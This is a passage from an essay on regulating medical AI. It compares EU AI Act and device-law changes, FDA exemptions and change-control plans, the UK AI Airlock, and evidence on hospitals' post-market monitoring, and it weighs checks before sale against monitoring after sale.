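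Fast-changing software also complicates the timing of adoption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models when firms should adopt AI based on their own returns, not harm to others. According to the paper, a pilot is valuable if the firm gains abilities that will survive the next change of AI model, while a large commitment to today's system may come too early. A hospital could apply this by using its pilots to learn things that will remain useful across versions, such as how to measure doctors' performance without AI.

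### Who bears the early harm?

All these calculations add up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. Reversible full adoption is worth 0.2 in the example because first-period patients lose 0.5 on average and second-period patients gain 0.7. The two groups may be different people. Someone whose cancer the tool missed in the first period does not benefit from its withdrawal in the second.

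The models assume away the question of who gains and who loses. Acemoglu and Lensman represent everyone as a single household, so the losses and gains always fall on the same party. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a government could produce any distribution it liked through lump-sum payments. But the government might not make these payments, and no payment can compensate a patient who has died.

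A defender of the sums can reply that delay also harms patients. If the tool is benign, a 5% pilot keeps it from 95% of patients for a whole period. Those patients are harder to identify than the ones a bad tool injures, but their loss is just as real. The defender can add that health services adopt many tools over a patient's lifetime, so most people will sometimes go first and sometimes benefit from those who did. This reply is fair if the turns are roughly equal, but it fails if the early users are always the people who can't afford a doctor, or if they are too ill to live until the second period.

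Careful pilot design can remove some of the conflict. In the large Thai field study, a specialist checked every image during the trial. Suppose such a check reduces the harm from a bad tool from −4 to −1. People in the pilot then gain 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, on average, so nobody has to accept an expected loss for the sake of later patients. But the pilot shows only how the tool performs under close supervision. Some of the original uncertainty returns when the specialist leaves, and the next group of patients will be the first to face the tool without that check.

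## How do regulators divide the work between design rules and evidence from use?

When a supervised pilot ends and the specialist stops checking every image, patients depend on what the law requires of the tool's maker and the hospital that uses it. Regulators can ask for evidence before a product goes on sale, when they mostly judge its design, or afterwards, when they can learn from its use. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all do both.

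| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | An outside body usually assesses the device; from August 2028 it will also apply the AI Act's rules on risk, data and human oversight | Makers monitor performance and report serious incidents; the AI Act adds duties for hospitals |
| United States | Makers usually show that a device resembles an earlier one; some decision support needs no review | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions; makers of exempt software need not |
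| Great Britain | Device rules, plus a test programme for difficult AI products | Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to plan surveillance and report incidents |

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its main requirements apply to *high-risk* systems. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI devices, including software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves.

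Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must identify and reduce its risks, train and test it on suitable data, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties resemble the upper levels of van de Poel's values hierarchy, because the Act sets out values and norms, while technical standards are supposed to supply the design requirements. The standards were late, which is one of the main reasons legislators postponed the duties.

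After selling a system, the maker must collect and analyse evidence of how it performs. Hospitals must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and monitor how the system works. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes what such monitoring could cover in medicine. Technical monitoring would track changes in the incoming data, error rates and software updates. Clinical monitoring would track late diagnoses, results for different groups of patients, and how often doctors override the software. Organisational monitoring would cover staff training and uses the maker never intended. A plan this broad might well have picked up the muted sepsis alerts, but it is more detailed than the Act.

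The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which companies enter under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, by August 2027. Since July 2026 the Act has also allowed makers of AI medical devices to test them in real conditions outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards and the ordinary rules on medical research. Companies can therefore gather some of the evidence from use before they sell a product.

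### What changed in 2026

Device makers wanted one set of rules instead of two, and the European Parliament supported them. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* contrasts Parliament's position with that of the Council, which represents the member states' governments and wanted to keep both sets. The Council largely prevailed in the agreement of 7 May 2026. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps AI medical devices in the high-risk category but delays the main duties by a year, to 2 August 2028.

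The law made some less noticed changes to what happens after sale:

- The European Commission no longer has the power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. It will publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027. Makers can fit their plans to their own organisation, but outsiders will find it harder to compare the results.
- Makers and hospitals must help their staff learn about AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.
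- Hospitals may, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as patients' ethnicity to look for bias in a high-risk system. Researchers exposed the bias in the American care-management program with a comparison of this kind. The law does not oblige hospitals to make one.

The treatment of older products may matter more than any of these. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. The ordinary device rules still apply, and hospitals don't suddenly lose tools that work. But the exemption also discourages improvement, because a company whose alarm misses many cases can avoid the new duties by leaving the design unchanged. It makes some corrections more expensive, when Collingridge wanted mistakes to be cheap to correct.

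The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which requirements to relax where device law already gives equal protection. This power covers makers' duties, such as those on risk management and data, but not the articles on hospitals' duties and post-market monitoring. The Commission can therefore reduce the work required before sale, while most of the work after sale stays in place.

The compromise may not last until 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the device rules that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Taylor Wessing, the device rules would then become the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. The proposal would also loosen classification rules for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*).

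The proposal has moved quickly. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the original text, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Member states agreed on their position on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* of fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Testing companies have a financial interest in these checks, but they also know what the checks find.

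The AI Act's high-risk label depends on whether a notified body has to assess the device. If looser classification moved some AI software into a class that makers certify themselves, that software would lose the outside check before sale and, as a side effect, the Act's high-risk duties after sale.

### The United States

Only 12 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared or approved devices in Lunde's count had posted trial results. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small, homogeneous groups of patients. Lunde adds that FDA clearance often opens the way to sales elsewhere, so poorer countries may receive tools that nobody has tested on patients like theirs.

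In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve some software changes in advance. A device maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release those changes without a new application.

The maker of the imaginary skin-cancer classifier could plan to retrain it every year on more photographs of dark skin, and release each new version only if sensitivity stayed at or above 90% for every skin tone on a fixed set of test images. This is a sensible way to let software improve. The European exemption for older products doesn't encourage makers to do this, although the AI Act has a similar provision for planned changes to systems that keep learning. But the plan controls changes in the software better than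 changes in how doctors use it, because a test on stored images cannot show that doctors have begun to examine moles less carefully.

The FDA does not review all decision support software, because in 2016 Congress excluded some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and give recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software. In 2022 the FDA said that software generally did not qualify if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

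The exemption therefore rests on a prediction that doctors will look at the reasons and disagree when they should. Nobody has to test that prediction before sale. The law doesn't require later evidence in its place, because the duty to report injuries to the FDA is also part of the device rules, so the maker is exempt from that too.

The FDA has taken some steps towards real-world monitoring. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and how to detect when it declines, but this request imposed no duties. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot in which a limited number of digital health companies can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, in return for collecting and reporting data from use.

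### The British AI Airlock

In 2024 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, set up the AI Airlock, a sandbox where companies work with regulators and the National Health Service (NHS) on problems that existing rules don't address well. The agency chose five technologies for the first round, including software that drafts part of a radiology report and a system that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals. The questions included how to explain a model's output, limit false statements by language models, and detect failures after a product is sold.

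Taking part in the programme does not count as approval. Regulators can learn from it where their rules are unclear, but five technologies are far too few to show how often such tools fail in ordinary hospitals.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at what was in place when two NHS deployments of AI began. Data protection and procurement were relatively complete. Staff readiness, local testing, monitoring and rules for stopping were less complete, and it was sometimes unclear whom to tell when a clinician disagreed with the AI. These are the things a hospital needs most after it signs the contract. However, two deployments are too few to represent the NHS, and the researchers did not check whether different assessors would have given them the same scores.

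### Does monitoring happen?

There is little evidence on whether hospitals monitor AI well or badly. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil infers that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which is too strong, since a team may have arrangements that its paper leaves out. Yesil also does not name the review or explain how the studies were chosen, so the finding is tentative.

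Monitoring can weaken when a tool moves from a pilot to wider use, as happened at a hospital in Brussels. Yuksel (2025) describes the hospital's assistant, which uses a large language model to search and summarise patients' records. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors had 482 conversations with it. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and over five months 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations, about six times as many per month, but the volume of feedback fell. If that means fewer comments per month, the number of comments per conversation fell to less than a sixth of its level in the pilot.

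Yuksel infers that routine use makes people report less and recommends adding automated monitoring. Reports may also have fallen because there was less to complain about, or because doctors who volunteer for a pilot are unusually willing to comment. Falling reports can mislead a hospital. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a month in a pilot and keen users report 20 of them. After the full launch it makes 600 a month, but users report only one in 50. The hospital receives 12 reports and may think the tool has improved.

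*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system that combines controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking for an AI agent built into patient records. The developers see this as evidence that continuous oversight is feasible, but say such examples are rare. They also point to a note-writing project that followed 20 providers through 8,527 patient encounters. It measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete, so a hospital could collect plenty of such data and still miss a false diagnosis in the record.

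Measuring a model's accuracy does not always reveal harm, since a harmful model can look more accurate once doctors act on its predictions. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers have argued enough for monitoring and should now work out how to do it. They need to establish which measurements should trigger action, and how to check a model when the true diagnosis arrives months later or never.

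Agyei (2026) argues in *Beyond the algorithm: addressing accountability gaps in clinical artificial intelligence* that it is not always clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI, and calls this gap an "accountability vacuum". The maker and the hospital can each reasonably expect the other to notice a problem first, because the maker sees few of the patients and the hospital may not be able to inspect the software.

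### The case for lighter entry rules

The industry's main complaint is duplication. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written for the trade association MedTech Europe before the May agreement, Olbrechts (2026) gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires its maker to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate approval process for the AI would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check", and that the same specialists should assess the whole device because all of it contributes to a patient's risk.

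That is a good argument against two approval processes, but the adopted law does not require two. The maker follows the device procedure, which includes assessment against the AI Act's requirements. The complaint still has some force, because satisfying two sets of rules takes extra paperwork and legal advice. But it supports merging the rules more than dropping any of them, and Olbrechts says the AI requirements should stay.

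*How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, an opinion piece in The Medical Republic, proposes exempting AI decision support from Australia's device rules when a clinician remains in the loop. It argues that clinicians do not need to understand every detail of a model if they have clear information about it, remain accountable and can override it, and others can audit its use. It also argues that a health system under strain would benefit from even modest help.

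The American exemption rests on similar reasoning, which suits a tool that finds a guideline or points out a missing test result. The reasoning is weaker when the clinician is unlikely to notice a mistake. The mammography radiologists could dismiss any mark the old software made, yet their accuracy did not improve. Being able to override the software also doesn't help when it fails to give a warning.

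### The case against

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the Parliament's plan to move medical devices out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. Under that plan, the AI safeguards would have depended on later additions to the device rules, with no guarantee of when they would arrive or what they would cover. Hospitals would have kept using the tools in the meantime. Olbrechts shares this concern about the transition, wants the Commission to write specific requirements quickly, and concedes that not all notified bodies have the expertise to assess AI.

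Health Action International's stronger objection is that many of the risks arise after a hospital has bought a device, when clinicians decide how far to trust it. The AI Act puts duties on hospitals as well as makers, whereas the device rules focus on makers and put no comparable duties on hospitals. Even if device law copied the AI Act's design requirements in full, it could therefore still omit the Act's rules on training, oversight and monitoring on the ward.

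The six clinical cases support this objection. Google could not darken the rooms in Thai clinics, and Epic could not decide alone how nurses would respond to alerts. But a legal duty to monitor will achieve little if a hospital lacks the money or staff to do it, and it may produce plans that nobody reads. The objectors show that hospitals need responsibilities, but not that the AI Act's version of them will work.

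### Can monitoring replace checks before sale?

Lighter entry rules make sense if people find and withdraw harmful tools quickly enough. To see how quickly that might have to be, suppose 100 tools are ready for sale. Each year, 90 of them would do 1 unit of good each, and the other 10 would do 10 units of harm each. A review would delay all 100 by six months and stop six of the harmful ones.

Skipping the review adds 45 units of benefit, because the 90 good tools come into use half a year earlier. Of the ten harmful tools, four get through either way, but the review would stop the other six, which together do 60 units of harm a year. Skipping is therefore better only if hospitals withdraw those six within nine months.

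| Length of review | Harm per bad tool each year | Skipping is better if withdrawal takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 units | 9 months |
| 1 month | 10 units | About 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 1 unit | 7½ years |

In practice, withdrawal has been slow. Epic's first sepsis model and Medicare's extra payments for computer-aided detection both lasted for years after unfavourable studies appeared. Nine months therefore looks optimistic for withdrawal, although these two products may not have been as harmful as the bad tools in the example.

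Relaxing checks before sale is defensible for tools that can do little harm, such as an assistant that finds documents for a doctor who then reads them. So is removing a check that repeats another one. Relaxing checks is much harder to defend for software that advises on urgent or irreversible treatment, at least until monitoring improves. Quick, inexpensive checks are the worst ones to drop. For example, comparing a risk score with stored records for each patient group delays a good product very little and can reveal a fault that clinicians might not notice for years.

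But thin monitoring after sale does not justify every possible demand before it. A longer review of stored images would not have revealed that staff mute alerts. For harms of that kind, regulators could allow early sale on conditions that make the harms likely to be found in use. The maker would register the product so that others could find out where it is in use. Hospitals would name the person responsible for monitoring and decide in advance what result would make them stop using the product. Permission to sell would expire after a set time unless the maker published results from use.

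An expiry date would be a burden for small companies, and hospitals would have to do some of the measuring. Regulators could reduce this burden by accepting shared studies and exempting low-risk tools. They would also have to enforce the date, which becomes difficult once thousands of clinicians depend on a product. But an expiry date would require makers to study their products or withdraw them, whereas at present a product usually stays on sale even if nobody collects any evidence.
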